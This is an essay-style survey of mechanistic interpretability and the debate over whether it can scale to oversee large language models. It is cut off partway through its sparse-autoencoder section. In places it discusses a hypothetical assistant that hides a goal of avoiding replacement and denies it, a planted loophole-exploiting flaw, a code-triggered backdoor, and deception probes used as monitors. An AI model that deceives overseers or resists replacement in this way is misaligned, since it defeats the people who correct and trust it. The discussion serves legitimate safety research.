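# Interpretability of complex AI models: the case that it will fail and the case for pursuing it for safety

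## What it means to understand a model from its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains a model's behaviour through the internal computations that produce it. Most of this work studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Researchers usually work by decomposition, splitting a model's internals into parts that they can describe one at a time and then working out how those parts interact. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because someone who could see how a model arrives at its answers might catch a harmful tendency that testing had missed. Researchers disagree about whether this can work for the largest models, and about whether any other approach can.

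### From text to numbers

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" three words back. In the other stage, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each vector separately. Both stages add their results to the existing vectors, so each vector is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

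The neurons sit in the MLPs; Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define them as the hidden units of those layers. In the simplest design a neuron takes the running vector $x$ and computes one number, its activation:

$$a = f(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ is a fixed list of numbers, $b$ is a constant, $w \cdot x$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The neuron then adds $a$ times another fixed list, $v$, to the running total. So $w$ determines what the neuron responds to and $v$ determines what it contributes. (Neurons in recent models multiply two such sums together, but the input and output lists play the same roles.) *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small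 open model, that pushes the output towards "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

A model's weights are numbers that stay the same whatever the input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input.

A model's weights start out random. Training software feeds the model text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, and later rounds of training reward good answers in a similar way. Engineers design the layers, write the rule for adjusting the weights, and choose the data, but nobody sets the weights by hand or writes code about rivers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei says such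 systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares researchers to a physicist who can see and move every atom. Anyone with a model's weights can rerun an experiment exactly, or change a single number midway and watch what happens. But researchers lack a higher-level account of what the model is doing. The paper describes this gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis: researchers know nearly everything about the implementation (which numbers multiply which) and rather little about the algorithm that the multiplications carry out.

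### Features, circuits and superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a model's parts, and treating them that way worked to a degree in early image models. Amodei recalls that some neurons detected wheels and others detected cars, and that the car neurons used wheel detectors for the lower part of the picture. Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

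Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something describable, and it may spread over many neurons. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of their model Claude. When they turned it up, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is decent evidence that the feature affects what the model says and doesn't just coincide with the topic. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. Amodei gives the example of a model answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

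Why would a network mix cats with cars? The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A toy case with two neurons and three features shows how that is possible. Let the features be French, baseball and tax law, and give each a pair of activations, spaced evenly around a circle:

- French: $(1,\ 0)$
- baseball: $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$
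- tax law: $(-0.5,\ -0.87)$

We check for a feature by multiplying each current activation by the matching number in the feature's pair and adding the results. If the text is only about baseball, the check for baseball gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. If we treat negative results as zero, the answer is exactly right, so two neurons have stored three features. When baseball and tax law appear together, though, the activations sum to $(-1,\ 0)$, and both checks give 0.5, half of what they should. This way of storing features is useful as long as they seldom appear together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the second neuron's activation rises for baseball and falls for tax law, and the first neuron's activation changes with all three topics.

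If real models work that way, looking at neurons one by one is the wrong approach, and researchers have to untangle the features first. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. But Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition and that most neurons are readable as they stand.

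### Three different aims

People use the word "interpretability" for at least three aims, and a result that counts as success for one may be of little use for another. To distinguish them, suppose a company has trained an assistant that ended up with an unintended goal of avoiding replacement by a newer version. When users ask about this, the model outputs a denial. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, includes almost exactly this case in his list of questions an overseer would want to ask: does the model have an objective that it would not admit to if asked directly? Amodei likens questioning the model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is not necessarily useless but is plainly unreliable.

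The most demanding aim is to explain the whole model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of reverse engineering as decomposing the network, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. A finished explanation of the suspect assistant would list everything the model represents and every mechanism that acts on those representations. Investigators could search the list for anything that serves to avoid replacement. If they found nothing, they could conclude that no prompt, however strange, would make the assistant try to avoid being replaced.

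That last step is what makes the approach attractive. Olah (2023) writes in *Interpretability Dreams* that for safety one wants claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally measures averages over familiar inputs and offers little information about the worst case on unfamiliar ones. A complete set of features might at least give investigators something to enumerate. Olah himself calls this idea "vague, highly speculative", but it guided a lot of work. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that full understanding by decomposition was historically the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, before its priorities shifted over the past year.

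A more modest aim is to explain one behaviour on given inputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, tracing its internal mechanisms in a variety of contexts. Suppose the suspect assistant has advised an engineer to postpone an upgrade. A good trace would show whether the advice came from features representing cost and technical risk, or whether a feature representing the model's own replacement contributed to it. This would be strong evidence about that conversation but not about the next one, where a different mechanism might produce the same advice.

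The third aim is to read off one internal property, usually for monitoring. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect that property from the model's activations. The company could collect examples of honest and deceptive answers, train a probe to tell them apart, run it on every reply the assistant gives, and send the high-scoring replies to a human. This takes little compute and doesn't require understanding how the model works. But the probe would not reveal what the hidden goal was, and the company can only train probes for properties that someone has already thought of.

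Olah uses image models to illustrate a subtler problem. A probe can find a "dog head" in a layer that has no dog-head detector yet, because the layer's detectors for snout, fur and eyes predict a dog head very well. Similarly, a deception probe might respond to talk of secrets in a model that isn't deceiving anyone. This may be tolerable when the probe is used as an alarm, where a false positive wastes some human time, but not when it is used to determine the model's goals.

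An exercise that Amodei describes shows how easily the aims are confused. One team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging for diagnosis, but the teams were looking for a flaw that was there. None of them had to certify a model as free of flaws, which only an explanation of the whole model might make possible.

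### The two theses

The sceptical position, here called the complexity thesis, is that it may be impossible to work out a large model's global behaviour by breaking the model into parts that people can describe. Global behaviour means what the model does across all the inputs it could receive.

A model's behaviour is trivially recoverable from its weights, because anyone who has them can run the model on an input and see what it does. The weights describe the model perfectly but are useless as an explanation. The question is whether a description can be compact and orderly enough for people to reason with and still hold across the inputs that matter. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt it in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the best-known statement of the sceptical case. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and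 say it seems unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) reports a more general version from sceptics he meets, though he does not share their pessimism. They argue that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the system until they are no use to anyone.

A one-paragraph explanation is a harsh standard, though, since nobody could understand a large database from one either. Olah hopes that features, however many there are, will turn out to be organised the way a database is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the optimistic view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn, where they generalise to new cases. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

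In its strongest form, the case for interpretability is the scaling thesis, the claim that interpretability is the only approach to overseeing AI that keeps working as models become more capable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains the reasoning in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). A sufficiently sophisticated deceptive model can output whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder, so overseers will have to look inside. Nanda used to believe this but no longer does. He agrees that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, are flawed, but he thinks interpretability has equally deep flaws. He first wrote his post as a reply to Amodei, then corrected it because Amodei's essay makes only the weaker claim that interpretability is *a* realistic path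 to reliable safeguards.

The scaling thesis is that other methods weaken as models become more capable, while interpretability does not. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. These are reasons to worry about reading a model's output, but they don't show that reading its activations will work any better.

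### What "scales" can mean

A method might scale with the size of the model, with the model's capability, or with the effort that people put in.

A model's size affects how many parts there are to explain. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there is more to explain per token in a larger model.

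Capability is different from size, since a newer small model can outperform an older large one. To scale with capability, a method must stay trustworthy as models get better at recognising tests or at reasoning without writing anything down. A probe scales well with size because it needs only about one multiplication per activation it reads, which is negligible next to the computation needed to run the model. That doesn't show whether it would still detect deception in a much more capable model.

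Effort is another obstacle. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which months of intensive work yielded a partial account of how the model did one task. At that rate, doubling the staff would partially explain only one more task. Using AI systems to do the interpreting might change the rate, and Olah suggests that this may be the best way for interpretability to keep up. But even a method that improved steadily with more funding could fail against a model capable enough to defeat it.

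The scaling thesis is about capability, while much of the complexity thesis is about size and what sort of system a large model is. Both could be true. According to the complexity thesis, people cannot work out the behaviour of the whole from descriptions of the parts, while the scaling thesis requires only that *some* way of looking inside keeps working longer than the alternatives. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour working with a model's internals, through patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. If both theses hold, the company with the suspect assistant could still run probes on every reply, and those might eventually be its only source of warning, but it could never show that the goal was absent.

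## The argument that a complex model's behaviour cannot be recovered from its parts

According to the complexity thesis, people may be unable to work out a large model's global behaviour from descriptions of its parts. This could mean that the task is impossible in principle, or that it is possible but would take far too much time or computing power in practice. It could also mean that a correct explanation exists but is too long for a person to take in. Such an explanation can still be useful, as an airliner's maintenance manual is to mechanics who will never read all of it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's AI Frontiers article uses "intractable" both for work that would take too long and for explanations that would be too long, so it helps to examine their premises separately.

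### Weak connections and emergent properties

Hendrycks and Hiscott's first premise is that AI models are complex systems, in which countless weak, nonlinear connections join huge numbers of components. "Nonlinear" means the effect of one component depends on what the others are doing, so researchers can't measure the effects separately and add them up. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only once the system is complex enough. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracing molecules.

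A system can have many weakly connected components and still be predictable from them. Physicists can derive the pressure of a litre of air from the motion of its more than 10²² molecules, because with so many molecules, individual differences average out. Averaging fails when particular local interactions matter. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay that makes a related argument, quotes ecologists who think such interactions matter in most ecosystems. They can predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a given gap. Language models must be partly like this too, since one "not" in a prompt can reverse the answer.

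So the premise depends on interactions. The smallest example is the exclusive-or, a rule that takes two inputs and outputs 1 when they differ:

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose all four rows are equally common and a researcher records only A. The output is 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, so A alone doesn't help predict it, and neither does B alone. A researcher who looked at each input separately would dismiss both, although together they determine the output completely and the full explanation takes one short sentence. If the researcher flips A while holding B fixed, the output changes every time, which shows that A matters. But the experiment can't show whether A raises or lowers the output in general, because that depends on B.

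Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If a windowless room has two lamps, each bright enough to read by, you can unplug either one and still read. Someone who only ever unplugged one lamp at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with reading. Observation works better than that experiment here, because anyone can see that both lamps are on. Unplugging both at once would also show that reading depends on the lamps.

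Both examples prove that studying parts one at a time can mislead, but they prove nothing against studying parts in combination. However, there may be too many combinations to search. A system of 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 10³⁰¹ possible subsets. If a model's behaviour depended on arbitrary groups of several hundred neurons, no search would ever find them. If it depends mostly on small groups, or on groups that researchers can guess from the wiring, the search may be manageable. The premise therefore supports the claim that behaviour cannot be recovered in practice, but how strongly depends on facts about trained models that can't be learned from a general comparison with the weather.

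Hendrycks and Hiscott do offer one such fact: models often keep much the same overall behaviour when researchers delete entire layers. They take this to show that we learn far less from components in isolation than from the organisation between them. The example of the lamps shows why this doesn't follow. A layer might be redundant, or it might do a job that the test never called for, and in either case it could have a function we can describe. The deletions do give us good reason to distrust any study that removes one component at a time.

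### Tacit knowledge

Hendrycks and Hiscott next draw on psychology, citing Polanyi's paradox that "we know more than we can tell". A driver, for example, may be unable to say why she chose one parking spot over the one beside it. A tree might have offered shade, but often many small factors influenced the choice without her noticing. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if people can't explain their own reasoning, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's.

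This is a decent argument against relying on a model's own account of itself. It is weaker against interpretability, because the driver's problem is lack of access. She can't observe her neurons or rerun the decision with the tree removed, whereas researchers can do the equivalent with a model as often as they like. The premise could still be right in another way. Perhaps a complete record of the decision would contain ten thousand tiny influences and nothing that could fairly be called the reason, in which case an explanation would exist but would be very long.

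### How much there is to compress

Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that their arguments reduce to this trade-off between detail and brevity. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about two billion times as much as a one-kilobyte paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they say, that might suggest that a much smaller model would have done the job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

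But file size is a poor guide to how much there is to explain. The multiplication table for ten-digit numbers has about 10²⁰ entries and would fill hundreds of millions of terabytes, yet the rule for long multiplication fits on a page. If the same table were filled with random digits, almost certainly no rule for producing it would be appreciably shorter than the table itself. Each bit cut from a description's length halves the number of possible descriptions, so fewer than one random table in a million has a description even three bytes shorter than the table.

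Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns this into a theorem. He measures the complexity of a function $f$ by the length $K(f)$ of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates $f$. Then

$$K(g) < K(f) \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for some input } x.$$

The theorem holds because, if $g$ matched $f$ on every input, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$ and would be shorter than the shortest program that does, which is impossible. Its implications are more limited than they may seem, because $K$ is the length of that shortest program, not the size of the file. $K$ is tiny for the multiplication table and enormous for the random one. There is no general method for calculating $K$, and nobody knows its value for any large language model.

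A trained model might resemble either of the two tables, and neural networks can certainly store random ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random labels, which can only be memorised. The amount they could store grew roughly in proportion to their size, at about 0.78 bits per parameter (a parameter is, for practical purposes, a weight). *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at about 3.6 bits for models in the GPT family. The two experiments are so different that we shouldn't expect the figures to match. At the higher rate, a trillion weights could hold 450 gigabytes of patternless information. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment had 1.5 billion parameters, but it suggests how much more than a kilobyte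 a trained model could hold.

How a model uses that capacity depends on its training data. As Morris and colleagues gave their models more data, the models memorised it until they reached capacity. After that, they memorised less of the particular dataset and began to generalise, learning the regularities that had produced the data. Ordinary text is full of regularities, and large models train on far more of it than they could store word for word.

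A large language model's grammar and arithmetic presumably follow rules that can be stated briefly, as a multiplication table does. Its knowledge of birthdays and capital cities can't be condensed in this way, since no rule leads from "Texas" to "Austin". A complete explanation of the model would have to list those facts, so it would almost certainly be long. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a long list of capitals is still easy to understand, and someone checking a model for hidden goals would care much more about how the model uses the facts than about the facts themselves.

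There is good evidence that some of this machinery can be described briefly. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss how Olah and his colleagues traced the circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works. Filters for simple edges and stripes combine into lines, and lines combine into curves. One of the researchers then built a copy by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. This is a strong check because, if the description had missed something important, the copy should have behaved differently.

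The curve circuit also weakens the inference that if a short explanation exists, a smaller model must too, because a network needs thousands of separate numbers to express a single idea about curves. But curves are among the simplest things an image model detects, and people already had the concept, so Hinton's point about pedestrians may well stand.

### What happens to the edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that even a nearly correct short explanation would leave out the unusual cases, which is where the danger often lies. They add, quoting the psychologist Bob Rehder, that people who look for explanations look for general patterns and so may overlook exceptions. That problem would remain even if the explanation were complete.

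Suppose a model refuses to help forge documents unless the request contains one particular 20-digit code. The explanation "it always refuses" is correct for all but one of the 10²⁰ possible codes, but wrong about the only case an investigator would care about. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error, which is negligible here, from its worst-case error, which is as large as it could be. His theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere. The error could be as minor as a different adjective or as serious as help with forging a passport.

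But adding one sentence that gives the twenty-digit code would correct the explanation. It was wrong because nobody had found the code, and a longer explanation by the same people would have been wrong too. A short explanation has to omit edge cases only when there are a great many of them with nothing in common. Otherwise the difficulty is finding them, so this is again a "cannot in practice" argument. It is a serious one, since nobody can test 10²⁰ codes one by one.

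### Computational irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that a very capable AI acting in a complicated environment will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run. By contrast, astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. The essay concludes that the most efficient way to predict the AI's behaviour is to run it in that exact environment.

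The essay uses the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from individual neurons upwards, as a warning. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted the project as premature, and a causally accurate model of the brain is still a long way off. The essay grants that detailed causal understanding of an AI model might be achievable with enough time and computing power, so its conclusion is really that interpretability will be too slow. Several commenters thought the Human Brain Project was a poor comparison. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, suggested that ordinary mismanagement and hype may have caused its failure. He also listed advantages that interpretability researchers have over brain researchers: exact knowledge of the wiring and the training data, identical copies to experiment on, and instant readings of every activation.

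Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of irreducibility, makes the bolder claim that machine learning finds computations that merely happen to work. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he trained simplified systems in which each cell of a grid follows one of two small rules. A program repeatedly changed one cell's rule at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. One target was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The program found many solutions, and most had no mechanism that Wolfram could identify, even though a person can build a simple solution by placing a single cell's rule strategically. He concludes that researchers can expect limited pockets of order but no "general narrative explanation".

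Wolfram's trained grids show that training need not find a solution a person would understand. But he judged most of them by looking at pictures, which probably wouldn't have revealed the curve circuit in InceptionV1 either. Training a system to produce one target from one starting point also doesn't reward it for learning a rule, because it never has to handle new cases. That may not fully explain the result, since Wolfram also trained his grids on a simple numerical function and again saw no mechanism. However, these systems are very small, and the curve circuit shows that training sometimes does produce a mechanism people can understand.

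Erik, who made the best objection in the essay's comments, agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's every action without running it, but doubted that this matters. The argument reminded him of "impossibility results that sometimes don't matter in practice", such as the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Learning still works because real problems are not an average over all possible ones. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. People can't predict its chess moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument should also apply to people, yet we predict people all the time from their goals and habits.

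An explanation can be useful even if it is no faster than running the thing it explains. A proof that a sorting program always returns a sorted list won't sort any particular list more quickly, but it covers every list. Safety claims also concern every input. Overseers can easily run a model on one prompt, but they don't know how it would behave on all the prompts they haven't tried.

Israeli and Goldenfeld show in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that such general knowledge can exist even for an irreducible system. They studied cellular automata made of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. All the cells update together, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. For each of the 256 possible update rules, they looked for a coarser system that would follow the original's large-scale behaviour while ignoring detail, and they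 found one for 240. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random, but if you group the cells in threes and count a group as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the groups follow a simple rule in which blocks of 1s shrink steadily from both ends.

Their most telling case is rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can and is provably irreducible. Yet the sequence 01010 can occur only in its starting row. This is easy to check, because five neighbouring cells depend on just seven cells in the row before, and none of the 128 possible settings of those seven produces 01010. So we can prove something about every later step from any starting row, even though there is no shortcut to predicting the system's future in detail.

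The guarantee is dull, and it was easy to find because one small rule applies everywhere. A language model has billions of different weights, and Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. The essayist made a similar argument in reply to commenters, that deceptive intent is probably a fine-grained property of the internals, which a coarse description would lose. Nobody has shown whether this is true. The essayist's argument about the environment is stronger. An AI agent's actions change what it encounters next, so even someone who knew exactly how it responds to each input could not predict what would happen once it was deployed in a world that nobody fully understands.

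The closest thing to a barrier in principle comes from cryptography. *against blanket arguments against interpretability*, an online essay, concedes that a model's weights could hide deceptive behaviour so well that no feasible inspection would find it, but argues that training will not necessarily produce everything a network can encode. Similarly, no method can verify every possible program, but engineers have mathematically proved that some real ones meet their specifications, including seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This is possible because programs that people write for a purpose are not arbitrary. How far trained networks share this advantage is an open question.

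### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

One way to test methods for studying complex systems is to try them on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The simulation included all 3,510 transistors and was accurate enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

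First they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, because a transistor helps to implement a simple operation, such as adding two bits, which one game happened to need during start-up and another did not. A few of these looked like *Donkey Kong* transistors or *Space Invaders* transistors, but their function was not specific to either game.

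The method neuroscientists use to find out what a neuron responds to was misleading as well. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the most recent pixel on screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors' function was not directly related to brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly identified some connections but missed others. The most successful method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and another matched its switching between reading and writing memory. The analysis therefore recovered real variables, but it never recovered what an engineering student learns about such a chip, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit, and stores the result, and that each of these units consists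 of smaller circuits built from logic gates.

This result is uncomfortable for optimists such as Potts, who replies to sceptics that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them should be much easier than understanding living things. The simulated chip was also closed and deterministic, and people had both built it and designed every part, yet complete access to it still didn't produce understanding.

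It doesn't support the complexity thesis either, because the chip's behaviour can be explained in terms of its parts. A researcher who concluded from these failures that no such explanation existed would have been wrong. The same caution applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointing interpretability results, because a method's failure is evidence about the method and only weak evidence about whether an explanation exists.

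All of Jonas and Kording's data came from the chip starting up three games, which exercises many functions at once. They write that disabling transistors could have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can easily narrow their tests in this way, since they can give a model thousands of prompts that differ in a single respect.

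### Explanations at several levels

The engineer's account of the chip moves between levels, from the cycle of instructions down to the transistors and back. The philosophers of science Kästner and Crook argue that mechanistic explanation in biology works this way too, and that critics who imagine it starting from the smallest parts and slowly working up are mistaken. Biologists start with something the organism does and split it into sub-functions. They look for the parts that perform each one, then put the parts back together, in a model or an experiment, to see whether they reproduce the behaviour. A part at one level can be a whole mechanism at the next level down, and biologists stop going down when further detail no longer helps.

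Applied to AI, this means that nobody has to inspect each of the 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, the example Kästner and Crook use. Researchers look for patterns that involve many parameters and often recur throughout a network. A fairly high-level explanation can then support predictions about new inputs. For example, OpenAI's image model CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that other labels will also fool the model.

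Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer Hendrycks and Hiscott directly in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that no level of description is inherently more mechanistic than another, so researchers can dismiss the charge that the field is reductionist. This reply succeeds as a point about the word "mechanistic", and it makes part of the disagreement look like one about terminology. On this broad definition, even representation engineering, the many-neuron approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, could count as mechanistic interpretability at another level of description.

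The reply doesn't show that large models have convenient levels to find. Engineers can check a bridge without considering its individual crystals because small-scale effects reach the large scale only through a few quantities, such as heat and strain. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* proposes that language models might have a similar separation, with deception at a high level where only a few processes are active at any moment. It offers this and its other optimistic stories only as counterexamples to the view that interpretability is hopeless, and rates none of them more than 50 per cent likely.

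This kind of research is also still slow and expensive, as Kästner and Crook accept, though they hope that findings about one model will carry over to the next. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as the models grow.

The argument from levels also creates a problem for anyone who wants guarantees. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts, and think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it serves a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. But a set of parts that works well for one purpose may leave out the mechanism that matters for another. Biologists can accept this because they seldom have to prove that an organism contains nothing beyond the parts they have described,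 whereas a company that wants to certify its assistant as free of hidden goals has to prove something similar about its model.

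## Splitting a model into learned features and circuits, and what is left unexplained

To explain a model through its parts, researchers must first decide what those parts are. Some have used the network's own units, others have trained a second model to find better parts, and OpenAI has tried training networks that are easier to separate into parts. Researchers have measured shortfalls in all three approaches. As with the microprocessor, these shortfalls may mean that researchers chose or labelled the parts badly, rather than that the model has no parts worth describing.

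### Neurons and attention heads

The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to look at the text that activates it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that most activated the same neuron began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

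Neuron 221 was fairly typical, since the neurons the researchers examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The same thing happened with randomly chosen directions. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random samples. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent for random directions, and 14 percent for random samples. The likely reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers its own small region of possible sentences.

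This counts against one way of labelling parts, but it doesn't show that the parts aren't there. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, but it was true in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions did have a meaning that carried over between datasets.

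Attention heads are larger parts. Each attention stage contains many of them, and each head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), the Chinchilla study that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, examines how the model answers multiple-choice questions. It covers only how the model gets from the right answer to the letter beside it, not how the model works out which answer is right. The 7-billion-parameter version can't do this seemingly trivial step. It chose the correct letter 26 percent of the time, about chance, while the large model did so 68 percent of the time.

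Chinchilla has 5,200 heads and MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 of them accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. They then ran the model on one question while replacing the activations of those 45 parts with their activations from a different question. The output mostly switched to the correct letter for the second question. So the methods other researchers had developed to locate the relevant parts of models hundreds of times smaller also worked on Chinchilla.

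Working out what the parts did was harder. The most interesting heads read from the letter beside the correct answer and copied it to the output. A head determines where to read by comparing a list of numbers computed at the current token, the query, with a similar list at each earlier token, the key. Lieberum and colleagues could compress these lists to three numbers each without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and the compressed keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. They guessed that the three numbers encoded "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work just as well when the options have random labels such as O, E, B and P. With these labels, however, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance at stake. The heads apparently respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the letters A to D.

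Here the choice of parts held up, but the short label for what they do was inaccurate. An accurate label would have to be longer and more complicated, which is mild evidence for the sceptics' view that faithful explanations grow unwieldy. The details the short label leaves out also matter in practice, because Lieberum and colleagues think they affect how the model handles odd inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

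### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Neurons and heads come ready-made, and there is no guarantee that they match what a model represents (though some researchers now argue that the field gave up on neurons too early). A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns a different set of parts from data. Researchers choose one place in the model, such as the running total after a particular layer, then run the model on a great deal of text and record the activations there. For each token this gives a vector $x$, and the SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. In the basic version described by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it does so in two steps:

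$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

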